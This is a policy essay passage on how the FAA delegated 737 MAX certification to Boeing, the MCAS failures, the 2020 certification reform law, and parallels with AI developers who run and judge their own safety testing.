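FAA managers also overruled their experts in Boeing's favour. At least 18 FAA officials thought that the MAX's rudder cable lacked the required protection from fragments of a broken engine, but managers accepted the design. In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected the removal of some lightning protection from the wings of another aircraft, the 787. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without it. The company appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision within a week. Neither feature contributed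 to the MAX crashes. Managers are entitled to overrule experts, but the committee found that they had not persuasively answered the objections about the rudder cable.

Industry also helped expand delegation. An FAA official and a Boeing employee co-chaired the 2012 committee whose recommendations led the FAA to enlarge the programme. This is weaker evidence of capture, because Congress had told the FAA to work with industry on certification.

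Much of what went wrong with MCAS looks more like ordinary error. FAA offices failed to share what they knew, and Boeing's engineers were too confident about how quickly pilots would react. The MAX's chief project engineer said he had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS depended on one sensor. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but limitations in the FAA's guidance had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

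Boeing contributed to that misunderstanding. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the international panel found Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

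Officials who act on false information may still be trying to serve the public, so deception alone doesn't prove that Boeing had captured the FAA. Deception and capture also call for different remedies. Making companies disclose more helps officials who lack the facts, but it does little to stop agency managers who have the facts from overruling their experts.

### The case for delegation

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The engineers who design a complex system often understand it better than any outsider could, and the FAA would struggle to hire enough people to replace them. According to FAA figures quoted by the House committee, deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before August 2018. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

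This is good evidence that delegation can coexist with a high level of safety. It is weaker evidence for the form of delegation Boeing used, because the FAA did not fully introduce the 2005 programme until 2009. Pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the safety record, so it is only limited evidence about certification.

A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft, rather than as a version of the 737, would not have made it safer. A Boeing engineer told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because the MAX had escaped newer safety rules. The engineer seems right about the cockpit warnings. It is less clear that a full review would have caught the problem with MCAS if Boeing had still described the software as it did.

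### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but with restrictions. Airliner manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the plane's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on a critical new feature. It must also approve the company's representatives, and managers may not interfere with their work.

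Later reviews found that problems remained. In February 2021 the Inspector General concluded that the FAA still did not thoroughly oversee Boeing's representatives and was short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The law was then only two months old, and AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) notes that the FAA had already addressed many of the deficiencies. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its representatives, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

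Congress also relaxed one of the law's requirements, which barred the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern cockpit warning system from December 2022. Boeing had two more versions of the MAX awaiting certification and said it might cancel the larger one. It also argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX had the same cockpit. Congress let both versions keep the old system, provided that Boeing added an improved angle-of-attack check and a way to silence false warnings, both on the new versions and on planes already in service.

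This was a better exception than the one the FAA had granted earlier, because elected legislators made it and got other safety improvements in return. But they put it in a huge spending bill, which left little room for debate. Boeing also benefited from its earlier choice to keep the old cockpit design, because the planes already flying with it had become a reason to build more.

### The parallel with AI developers

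AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as "effectively auditing its own design". AI developers do much the same when they write and judge their own safety tests. Anthropic, for example, decides whether the conditions in its own policy apply. An employee who finds a dangerous ability in a model may have to report it to managers who have already planned the model's release.

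The MCAS redesign suggests a more specific risk. Developers often change a model after testing it, and further training or new tools could make the earlier results misleading. A regulator could require them to repeat the relevant tests and report the results whenever a change makes a model significantly more capable.

The FAA had binding technical standards, and Boeing could not sell the MAX to American airlines until the agency had accepted its account of MCAS and certified the plane. The American state AI laws let developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards and release a model without approval, so often only the developer judges whether the model is safe enough. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the four-second guideline for pilots, because researchers have not agreed on which test results would show that a model is safe.

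The FAA could also ground every MAX in the United States once it accepted that the plane was dangerous, but no regulator can stop all use of an AI model after people have downloaded its weights.
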